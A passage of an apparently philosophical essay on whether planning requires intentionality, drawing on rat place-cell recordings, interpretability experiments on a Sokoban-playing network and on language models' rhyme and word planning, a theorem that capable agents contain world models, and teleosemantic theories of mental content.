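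Place cells also fire in sequence while a rat runs. In *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, Wikenheiser and Redish (2015) found that these sequences reached farther ahead of the rat on journeys to distant goals than to near ones, and that they predicted where it was going. Once the rat arrived, the sequences looked much the same wherever it had started.

A running rat usually faces its goal, so a sequence that seems to point at the goal might only point forwards. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* used a maze that separates the direction of the goal from the directions in which the rat is facing and moving. The sequences pointed towards the remembered goal whichever way the rat was facing or moving, and the goal influenced them more strongly before correct choices. However, *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal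 Ripples* found no goal-oriented sequences during running, although it did find that resting bursts quickly came to represent a newly learned goal. There is broader support for resting bursts representing goals. For example, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* found that sequences in the three seconds before an animal set off differed according to where it was going.

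### What recordings leave open

When researchers decode a rat's destination from its neurons, they show that the information is available to someone with electrodes and a computer. This doesn't establish that the rat's brain uses the information, or even that the neurons represent the destination.

*Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* describes an experiment in which six rats ran four routes through a maze, the middle two leading to the same goal. While a rat was still in the start box, the researchers could predict its destination better than chance from about eleven cells on average. But the cells fired differently on the two routes to the same goal, so they were representing the route, and the researchers could work out the destination from that. In the same way, you can often tell where a commuter is going from the platform she is standing on, even though the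 platform isn't about her destination.

*Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* found that firing in both regions predicted a rat's left or right turn while it was still in the corridor that both routes share. The firing might represent a plan, but it might also be a trace of the last turn, if the rat usually alternates, or an effect of the rat already leaning to one side. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths* reports that this switching between paths grew stronger as rats approached the decision point but didn't appear to control their choice directly.

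To show that a state guides action, researchers have to change the state and see whether the action changes. Pfeiffer and Foster mention a few experiments that do this. In *Awake hippocampal sharp-wave ripples support spatial memory* (2012), Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues used a computer to detect the electrical ripple that accompanies a burst and cut the burst short with a pulse of current. The rats then made more mistakes when the correct arm depended on which one they had just visited, but they could still find their way back to the centre. So something about the bursts matters for flexible choice. But the pulse disrupts a burst whatever path it traces, so the experiment doesn't show that the path itself matters.

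A decisive experiment would make the cells trace the left arm when the rat was about to go right, and see whether the rat went left. Robinson and colleagues ran a partial version of this test in 2020, in *Targeted activation of hippocampal place cells drives memory-guided spatial behavior*. They trained mice to lick for a reward at one spot in a virtual corridor. When they stimulated a few of the place cells for that spot, the mice tended to behave as though they had reached it. This is good evidence that what place cells stand for affects what an animal does, although the cells in this experiment stood for where the mouse was rather than somewhere it might go.

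Rats therefore pass the first half of the test easily. They probably pass the second half too, since it would be odd for a brain to produce such accurate previews of its next move and not use them, but there is still little direct evidence that it does use them.

### A network that pushes boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player moves around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and one careless push near the start can make a level impossible to solve. Bush and colleagues used a version with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid.

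The researchers studied a network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning. It received rewards for good play, but it had no built-in model of the game to look ahead with and no separate part for learning one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) contrasts this with model-based systems, in which the designers decide where the model goes. If a model-free network has anything like a model, training produced it and somebody has to find it. This network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, and the researchers call each run a tick. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

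Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner would keep track of two things for each square: which way a box will next leave it, if one ever does, and from which side the player will next step onto it. They looked for both with linear probes. A probe takes the network's 32 numbers for one square, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. It does this once for each possible answer (up, down, left, right or never) and picks the answer with the highest total. The researchers fitted the weights on 3,000 games, using what the network went on to do as the correct answers, and tested the probes on 1,000 others. A probe this simple can't solve Sokoban by itself, and probes given the board instead of the network's numbers did far worse, so the network must have done most of the computation.

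If you draw the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, they usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch these routes form, some growing forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In some levels the arrows first traced an obvious short route that couldn't work, then changed to a longer one that could. When the researchers held the player still for the first five moves, which gave the network fifteen extra ticks, the arrows matched the player's later moves more and more closely.

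The researchers then tried the kind of swap that would settle the matter in rats. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network would normally take the short one. Along the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's numbers. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads along it. They left the board unchanged and counted the intervention as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels in which the player had to take the long route and another 200 in which a box did. For comparison, they also tried adding random numbers of about the same size.

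| Layer changed | Player's route: probe weights | Player's route: random numbers | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random numbers succeeded surprisingly often with the player's route, and their success varied widely from one set to another. This may be because almost any disturbance along the short route can make the network leave it. The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing, because random numbers hardly ever worked there, while the probe's weights worked four times out of five.

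Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the network from the first 50 million moves of its training, and found that the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the arrows were well formed.

So on the second half of the test, the evidence is better for the network than for the rat, because researchers can read and rewrite every number in a network and can't yet do anything like that to a rat. This doesn't make the network the better planner, since it has only ever played one game, while a rat can find food, avoid cats and raise young. But to be consistent, someone who accepts the recordings as evidence that rats plan would need a reason other than the network's being made of silicon to dismiss stronger evidence of the same kind.

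### Information the network doesn't use

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a network of the same design on standard hard levels instead of specially made ones. Their probe correctly predicted box moves fifty steps ahead at least 90% of the time. When they changed the network's numbers to send a box in a different direction, the box went that way 49% of the time. Some of the failures were sensible, because the new direction would have got the box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked 82% of the time without getting the box stuck.

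Their other probes show why reading information out of a network isn't enough. They scored the probes on a scale that counts both misses and false alarms, where 100 is perfect. The probe for the player's own moves scored 72, but using it to change the network's numbers changed what the player did only 7% of the time. The probe for which box the network would move next scored 74 and had an effect 5.5% of the time. Decoding alone would have made all of these look like parts of the plan.

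*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives part of the explanation. A fitted probe gives weight to anything that helps it predict the answer, including numbers that only correlate with the plan. This time the researchers inspected the network directly, one channel at a time, where a channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square. Many channels had a simple meaning. In one of them, for instance, a high value at a square means that a box there will go left. Changing the channels for the player's movements altered its next move 53% of the time, compared with at most 21% using the probe. The figure isn't higher because the network uses these channels only when the player isn't pushing a box.

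They also erased what various channels had stored from earlier moves. Erasing the 59 channels that hold paths cut the solve rate by about 58%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by about 10%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41%, so the larger drop wasn't only due to erasing more channels.

### Does it compare plans?

A network could have a plan that steers it without ever having considered another plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network has a plan but, with low confidence, that it doesn't search. By search they meant generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out and picking the best. They looked for a state that recorded a plan's value and didn't find one. The levels on which the network needed extra time also didn't tend to be the ones where a standard search program has to examine the most positions.

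The researchers did find that the network gains extra computing time by delaying. In some levels the player walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces the network's reward. At the start of these circles the arrows were worse than at comparable moments in other games (51 against 68 on the same scale), and they improved faster while the player was circling. When the researchers gave the network six moves' worth of extra computation at the start of a level, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

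The case for search looks stronger in the 2025 paper. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out from the network's connections how it builds a path. Some connections start short paths next to boxes and targets, and others extend them one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value appears at that end and spreads back along the path, which weakens it and lets another replace it. If two paths leave the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. They tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when they removed the connections between the two channels, both stayed active.

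So the network does hold competing plans and settle on one, but it compares them crudely. Nothing in these channels records a path's length, and shorter paths tend to win only because they join up sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

Under the strict definition, a planner must evaluate plans by their predicted consequences. The network seems to do this when it drops a path because the box would hit a wall, but it does not when it chooses a path because that path joined up first. It therefore counts as a planner, though a much less thorough one than a chess program using minimax. Requiring a planner to score every alternative would rule out a good deal of human planning. The cook who wanted leek soup, for example, dropped the idea of going home first without scoring anything.

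If the arrows represent anything, they should also be able to misrepresent it. The researchers checked the arrows against what the network later did, so an arrow that the network abandoned counted as an error. But abandoning a plan isn't a mistake, any more than it was for the cook. An arrow is more clearly wrong when it belongs to a route that no box could follow, like the obvious short routes that the network sometimes starts with, because it gets the board wrong whatever the network does next. A rat's burst would be wrong in the same way if it traced a path through a wall. Pfeiffer and Foster's arena had no interior walls, so they couldn't test whether the bursts take account of walls. Widloski and Foster reported in 2022 that the bursts do, and that their paths change when experimenters move the barriers.

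### What every capable agent must contain

Besides the Sokoban network, Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one that plays a small version of Pac-Man. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) used methods from animal research to find planning-like behaviour in model-free networks that forage in a simulated world with predators. But examples can't show what all planners have in common, and these provide little evidence about very different systems, such as those that predict text.

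In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result about any sufficiently capable agent, however it works inside. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which it can get from any state to any other. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They define a world model as a good estimate of all these probabilities.

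The agent can pursue many different goals. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of items in the longest sequence. "Clean the kitchen, then the living room, then go back to the charger" has a depth of 3. The failure rate *δ* measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, this agent achieves it at least 72% of the time.

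Suppose an agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* on all goals up to depth *n*, where *n* is more than 1. Then someone who gives it goals and watches what it does can estimate every *P* with an error of no more than

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent that never fails, this comes to √(0.5 / (*n* − 1)). At *n* = 11 the error is at most about 0.22, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.72, which is not much use. At *n* = 101 the error is at most about 0.07, or 0.1 if the agent fails half the time. For a rare transition that happens one time in a hundred, the bound at *n* = 101 is 0.014, which is more than the probability itself, so even a very capable agent might not know that the transition can happen.

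The method offers the agent a choice of bets. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. A researcher gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left first and then have the door open at most twice in ten pushes, or it can turn right first and then have the door open more than twice. The second is more likely to succeed, by 62% to 38%, so the best robot turns right. If the researcher changes "twice" to "three times", the first becomes more likely, by 65% to 35%, and the robot turns left. The researcher can tell from where the robot switches that the door opens about three times in ten, without looking inside the robot or touching the door.

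Richens and colleagues tried a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent is perfect at every goal it has to achieve with its next action, an observer can't learn anything about the probabilities from its choices. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. This fits the distinction between planning and simply responding to what is in front of you.

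*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state of the world.

This version requires a failure rate below one half, because the method relies on either-or choices and an agent that flips a coin between two options always achieves at least half the best possible success rate. It also requires deeper goals. In the fifty-fifty case, reducing the error to about 0.07 takes a depth of 201 instead of 101.

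Cifuentes acknowledges that the result is odd. When the agent can't see where it is, it can achieve these goals by moving almost entirely at random, and its knowledge shows only in its first move. It can also achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because the goals concern the state of the world and not what the agent observes. If the goals were about its observations, an agent could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world. The result might also be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

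Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's behaviour encodes a model of the world, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table could list the best action for every goal and every history. An observer could recover all the probabilities from it, but nothing in the table would form or evaluate a course of action. The theorem does show that an agent can't be good at a wide range of long tasks unless its behaviour encodes this information. To find out whether the agent uses it, researchers still have to study the agent's internals, as they did with Sokoban.

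### Brooks and the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that intelligent machines could do without such models. Richens and colleagues summarise his 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation* as proposing that "the world is its own best model" and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action. His group at MIT built robots on this principle, including Herbert, which wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. When Herbert's arm detected that the wheels had stopped, it started to reach for a can without any command from a central program.

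There are good reasons for this view. A model takes work to build and goes out of date as soon as someone moves a chair, whereas a robot that looks again gets the latest information without having to maintain a model. The theorem doesn't refute Brooks, since he objected to building explicit models into machines, and a machine without one might still behave in a way that encodes the probabilities. The result about immediate goals even supports his view.

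Brooks's approach has trouble when the relevant information isn't in view. A rat at a fork can't see the chocolate round the corner or a journey it hasn't made. Sokoban should suit his approach better, because the whole board is visible at every move and the network could in principle just react to it. But when Bush and colleagues changed the arrows without changing the board, the network followed the arrows. Brooks was still partly right, because when Taufeeque and colleagues forced a bad plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan from the board and followed that. The network keeps a plan but also keeps checking the board and can revise the plan, much as the cook would change hers if she passed a different shop that was open.

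None of these experiments shows what makes an arrow about a box. Suppose engineers connected the trained network to a real warehouse, with an overhead camera supplying the picture and a robot doing the pushing. The same numbers would now steer wooden crates. They might still be about coloured squares, or they might have come to be about crates when the camera was connected. Rewriting the numbers wouldn't show which is true, because the crate would move in either case. The answer depends on whether a state gets its content from its history or from what it does now.

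## A language model: planning in a system trained to predict text

While the Sokoban network moves a player around a board, a language model can only add tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words, to the text it already has. During training, engineers adjust the network's numbers until it is good at predicting the next token in a huge collection of human writing. Plans aren't part of this procedure, so it isn't obvious that a language model would have any. If it has plans, they could be in the text, where anyone can read them, or in the network's internal activity, where researchers have to search for them.

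### Plans on the page

Plans that a language model writes out as text are easy to find. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss "language agents", which combine a language model with a program that stores memories and carries out actions. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident had a file in English recording its backstory, goals and observations. The program fed the most important entries to a language model, GPT-3.5, which wrote a plan for the next day. The program added the plan to the file, and the plan shaped what the resident did. One resident, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting everyone, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the arrangements.

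Smallville is crude by present standards. As of late 2026, language agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Written plans clearly meet two of the three conditions for planning, since the agent forms them and they influence what it does. It is harder to show that the agent evaluates them. An agent may write that one option would take too long and another would be quicker, but that comparison might not be what produced the choice. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a simple case of this. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it had done so. It described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. But inside the network, one group of states had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the network combined the two to produce the answer.

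### A rhyme before its line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke the network's activity down into features, which are patterns that each tend to be active for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, whereas a model without a plan might find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the wording in the middle of the line changed to suit "habit".

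The researchers could also inject a new word. When they activated a feature for "green" at the line break after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turned this result into a definition of planning. They say a model plans if it has an internal state that represents a word it hasn't written yet, and that state causes the model both to write the word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

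The second condition is needed because the first is too easy to meet. A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may have a state for "Austin" as soon as it gets to "Texas", and removing that state may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so the state had no effect on the word leading up to "Austin".

In their simplest test, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". They tried this on five models from the Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). All five did well when the right word was "a", which is much more common. When it was "an", the two smallest still wrote "a" every time, the middle two were sometimes right, and only the largest was right more than 80% of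 the time. The smaller models sometimes chose the wrong word even when they had computed what should come next. In a similar test with "is" and "are", they could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

The researchers then intervened on the features for the planned word. Switching them off made the models worse at predicting "an". Multiplying them by five made the models much better at cases they had failed, whereas boosting random features didn't help. Most of this influence passes through other features that help choose between "a" and "an", rather than through a learned association that directly links "accountant" to "an". When the researchers changed the "accountant" feature while holding the rest of the network's features fixed, the effect became much weaker.

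This is planning on about the smallest possible scale. Neither of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions requires the model to compare "accountant" with another word or to predict what would follow from writing it. The network selects a means that fits an end, but the test doesn't show that it evaluated the end.

The Qwen-3 models planned much less when writing a whole line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending caused the network to retrieve the sound of the first line's last word. When the researchers replaced that sound with a different one, the larger models ended the line on the new sound about 40% of the time, so they were planning forward.

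To test for backward planning, the researchers cut the last word off both the original line and the line the model had written after the change, then compared how easily the model could finish each with the new rhyme. They found almost no difference. The new sound had altered some of the words in the line, but it hadn't led the model to write a line that suited the new ending. The larger models showed some hints of backward planning. In a few couplets, a feature for a particular word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night", and activating such features in ordinary prose sometimes produced the whole phrase.

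Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on existing text does little to encourage planning. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant", the training text still supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word. A model that learns by trial and error, as the Sokoban network did, has to continue from its own mistakes, so its training may encourage planning more.

### Looking in the wrong place

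Lindsey and colleagues found the model's plans at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined the same point in fourteen models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Simple probes could predict the coming rhyme from the network's state at the line break, and the signal was clearest in the larger models.

They then ran pairs of prompts that were identical except for the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the network's state at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table gives the percentage of second lines that rhymed with the other prompt's word, for four of the models.

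| Model | Swap at the last word of the first line | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on its state at the line break. In the other thirteen models, the swap there never worked more than 7% of the time, so the information could be decoded but the models didn't use it, as with some of the Sokoban probes. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five of the components that carry information from one position in the text to another.

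The other models may still plan their couplets. The experiment used five pairs of words and changed one position at a time, so it could have missed a plan spread over several positions. A language model also doesn't need to store the rhyme at the line break, because the first line is still in the text. Brooks's robots could do without a stored model of the room because they could look at it again. Similarly, these models may use the word "fright" again at every step instead of storing a rhyme. This swap can't distinguish a model that rebuilds its plan whenever it needs one from a model that has no plan.

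When a rat pauses at a fork, its brain also represents the path it doesn't take. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for something similar in the language model Gemma-4-31B. The model received a written description of branching paths with rewards at their ends and had to answer A or B. Sion recorded the model's state just before it answered and trained probes to decode from that state a place on the path it was about to reject. The puzzles came in pairs, and the first probe got both puzzles right in only 2% of 293 pairs, about the same as guessing. A method that ignored the model's state and used only some features of the text and the model's answer got both right in 19.5%.

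The problem was the probe, which could hardly identify even the places that the description explicitly named. A better probe did well, but it may have found the place on the rejected path by elimination, since there were only two possible places at that point, one on each path. Sion therefore built pairs of puzzles in which the chosen path stayed the same while a dead end and a rewarded route on the rejected path swapped positions. The probe then identified the continuation of the chosen path 76% of the time. On the rejected path it was right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

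The model may never work out the route it rejects, or it may represent that route more faintly or in a different form, which a probe that detects the chosen route could miss. When the description gave the changed rules earlier, the probe's success on the rejected route rose to 70%, although that doesn't show that the model had explored it. Sion treats these follow-up results as exploratory, and they come from one model. The model also had to answer with a single letter, whereas an agent with room to write could set out both routes and compare them in writing.

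Plans may also become firmer as a model writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, had two small models guess the heights of sixty random people. The network's state predicted nearby numbers much better than distant ones. But its predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, until for one model they were almost perfect. The researchers think this is because a model's own text is more familiar to it than a human's prompt. A list that settled into a repeating pattern would also become easy to predict, though, so this is weaker evidence of planning than the swaps.

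### Beliefs and desires in a language agent

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, according to the leading theories of belief and desire, language agents already have both. Robert Stalnaker, for example, held that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The resident who organised the party had such a disposition, and also satisfies the theories of Dennett and Davidson, because little besides the goal of a party connects its many conversations around the town.

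Unlike these theories, Jerry Fodor's requires a particular internal structure. He holds that beliefs and desires are internal states that can be true or false, or satisfied or not, that cause behaviour, and that mostly obey the generalisations of common-sense psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentences in an agent's file meet these requirements, and conclude that "their language of thought is English!" They say much the same about David Lewis's version of functionalism, because the designers built the files to do the jobs that common sense assigns to beliefs and desires.

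They acknowledge some exceptions. If the relevant causal roles are those that scientists discover in human brains, a language agent may be too different to qualify. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks belief partly consists in dispositions to have certain experiences, so on his theory an agent that feels nothing is at best a borderline believer. And some philosophers define desire as a disposition to feel pleasure. But the argument requires only one of the favourable theories to be true.

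The appeal to Fodor is the weakest part. An English sentence can be true or false, but the one in the file might get its meaning from English speakers, as the word "cream" on an envelope does. A better defence would start from the sentence's effects. The sentence leads the agent to send invitations even if no human ever opens the file, whereas the word on the envelope has no effect until somebody reads it and goes to the shop.

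*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) makes a similar case for language models that have no files. It considers novel reference, where a model seems to refer to something in a way it can't have copied from earlier text. If attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model explains this more easily than describing its workings does, then on a theory like Dennett's this is direct evidence that the model has them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more cautious, and doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent.

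### Words or the world

One reply is that a language model's states are about text and never about the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. A very clever octopus listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict what each will write, and eventually takes the place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but it fails when a good answer depends on circumstances it can't observe. For example, it might fail if the other person asked how to mend her shelter with what was lying on the beach. Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone.

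This is a good reason to doubt that the octopus knows about shelters, but not to doubt that its states are about something. A state that stands for a word the model hasn't yet written is about that word, and it can cause a failure if the word doesn't rhyme. A couplet requires nothing outside the text, because a rhyme on the page is a real rhyme. The objection therefore concerns what a model's plans are about, and doesn't weaken the argument from planning to intentionality.

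Some evidence also suggests that the states track more than strings of letters. Hanna and Ameisen ran a Spanish version of their test, with "el pulpo" (the octopus) as one of the answers, and the features they found for the planned words respond to the English equivalents. Freire and colleagues mention a network that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal state for the board, and when researchers altered that state, the network's moves changed. But Freire and colleagues point out that a match between internal states and the world doesn't by itself show that the states represent the world.

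An agent with tools is in a better position than the octopus. When it changes a program and runs a test, the result depends on what the program does, not on what the agent predicted. A camera may help a model less than one would expect. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) cites studies in which models that receive images still rely mostly on text and describe things that aren't there. This serious defect shows that these models often get the world wrong, but not that they have no states about it.

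### Characters and choices

Another reply is that there is a plan, but it doesn't belong to the model. Murray Shanahan and colleagues, whose view Freire and colleagues summarise, recommend treating a model's conversation as role play. A model can play a cautious doctor in one conversation and a reckless gambler in the next, so the gambler's announcing a plan to win back the money does not show that the network wants money.

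This objection works well against taking a model's statements about itself at face value, but less well against attributing plans to an agent that acts. An actor who plays a host doesn't have to feed anyone, but the resident in Smallville really did contact the others and arrange the party, within its simulated world. If a model playing a gambler had access to a bank account and gambled the money away, the loss would be real. The objection does show that we can't assume the aim will remain when the character changes.

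At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random using those probabilities. Keshet's more basic objection is that this is not choosing, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an action. Keshet says the same of models that write out several lines of reasoning before answering, because they select among the results by likelihood or consistency and don't recognise any of them as a reason.

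Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but the experiments examined the computation that comes before the draw. The feature for "accountant" makes "an" more probable before a token is drawn, and engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, as Yan and colleagues did. The network only computes probabilities, and a chess computer only passes currents through circuits, but neither fact rules out planning.

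Keshet's conclusion is also narrower than the title suggests. It concerns moral responsibility, which Keshet thinks requires an agent that can treat its actions as its own and stand by them. Keshet accepts that people can assess a model's outputs as correct or incorrect, but considers this a thin kind of normativity that thermometers have too. But a planner, unlike a thermometer, uses a wrong reading to decide what to do next. In Keshet's best example, which is about commitment, a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, with no way to reconcile the two. This is a fair point about a model that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, but an agent that saves its statements to a file might have access to both.

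### Which unit plans

If the party in Smallville goes ahead, the language model is a poor candidate for its planner, because the same model wrote every resident's plans and would have kept none of them without the files. The model is a much better candidate for the planner of "an accountant", because the state for "accountant" and the choice of "an" both occur inside it in a single step.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give a reason to hesitate before choosing the character, the candidate that common sense suggests. They argue that a marionette, however lifelike its movements, has no beliefs because the explanation of everything it does depends on the puppeteer's thoughts about what it will do. They say the same of characters in a novel, whose author works out how each would act.

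Their own example may fail this test. If the network has beliefs about what a party-loving resident would do next, as a literal reading of the role-play view would suggest, then the resident is its marionette. So anyone who accepts the argument from novel reference, and credits language models with minds of their own, has less reason to credit the characters with minds as well.

The difficulty mostly disappears if the planner is the model together with its memory and tools. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the language model to an agent's cerebral cortex, and nobody thinks a person is a marionette because her cortex produces her plans. On this view, the character describes what the whole system is like and what it is trying to do. Abel and colleagues would point out that someone still has to decide where to draw the boundary. The party gives us a reason to draw it around the whole system,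 because we could predict the party from the network and the file together but not from the network alone.

The choice of unit also affects what can count as a mistake, because the agent's file contains records that the network alone lacks. When a programmer puts a minus sign in front of a chess program's scoring rule, nothing else in the machine conflicts with the change. But if someone tampers with the agent's file and changes its goal from holding a party to staying at home, the file still contains the invitations, the guests' answers and the arrangements for the day, all of which count against the new goal. If the agent then stays at home, it fails by a standard that its own records support, whether or not anyone is watching.

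## Swampman and the vending machine: whether meaning depends on history

The records in an agent's file can count against changing its goal only if they are about something, such as guests and a party. Many philosophers think that what a state is about depends on how it came to exist. If they are right, a system could plan as well as any person and still have no thoughts.

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't recognise the friends, because he had never met them. He also thought that Swampman meant nothing by the sounds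 he made, because he had never learned to use them.

Suppose Swampman plans his day before he leaves the swamp. He compares the road home with a short cut across the fields, expects the fields to be flooded, and takes the road to be back for lunch with his wife. At least, that is how we would describe the same brain activity in Davidson. If Swampman's states are about nothing, he seems to be a planner without intentionality, which is the counterexample the argument from planning has to rule out. A defender could reply that he doesn't plan, because planning requires states that stand for outcomes and he has none. This reply saves the claim that all planners have intentionality, but it makes planning depend on the past, so a system's organisation no longer determines whether it plans.

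### What a state is supposed to do

Teleosemantics is the best-developed theory on which Swampman has no thoughts at first. It explains what a representation is about by the proper functions of the systems that produce or use it. An item's proper function is what it is supposed to do, and on most versions of the theory, this depends on the item's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the pineal gland, whose function is to secrete melatonin. A diseased gland that can't secrete any still has this function, because natural selection preserved earlier glands for secreting it. Hearts thump as well as pump blood, but thumping isn't their function, because it isn't why animals have hearts.

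The main attraction of teleosemantics is that it allows a mental state to misrepresent things. Suppose you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Since paper caused this state, the state represents paper as well as cats, and you haven't made a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the state would mean "cat or crumpled paper or anything else that might cause it." Teleosemantics avoids this problem because it holds that the state is supposed to respond to cats, and a state can fail to do what it is supposed to do, just as a gland can.

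Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed this idea differently. Dretske started from indication. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if, in that neighbourhood, it never rings otherwise. If squirrels start setting it off, its ringing no longer indicates a visitor, so indication can't be wrong. But a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so. According to Dretske, a state represents what it was recruited to indicate, meaning that the state came to control some behaviour because it indicated that thing.

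Millikan looks instead at a representation's consumers, the systems that use it. A vervet monkey's leopard alarm sends other monkeys into the trees. In the past, climbing helped them when there was a leopard, so the alarm represents a leopard, even if the monkey that gave it had seen only a shadow.

### The frog and the pellet

A frog that catches flies will also snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. If the state that triggers the snap is about flies, or about food, the frog has misrepresented the pellet. If the state is about small, dark, moving things, the frog has represented the pellet correctly but swallowed something useless. Natural selection favoured frogs with this state in places where small, dark, moving things were often flies, so the history seems to fit either interpretation.

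On Millikan's approach, the frog's state is about food, because the systems that use it, including the stomach, benefit only if there is food. Karen Neander argued that it is about small, dark, moving things, because biologists mention these when they explain how the frog's visual system works, and because a frog that snaps at a pellet has nothing wrong with its eyes. Answers like Neander's make the content less demanding, but it is hard to know where to stop. If we keep going, we eventually reach "dark patch on the retina", which is almost never wrong.

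*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett 1988) gives an example in which the modest answer misses the point. Many animals have neural machinery that responds to patterns with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that they have it because, before church fronts and suspension bridges existed, almost the only such patterns were other animals facing the viewer. So the signal means roughly that someone is looking at you. It produces false alarms, but an animal that waited for better evidence might react too late.

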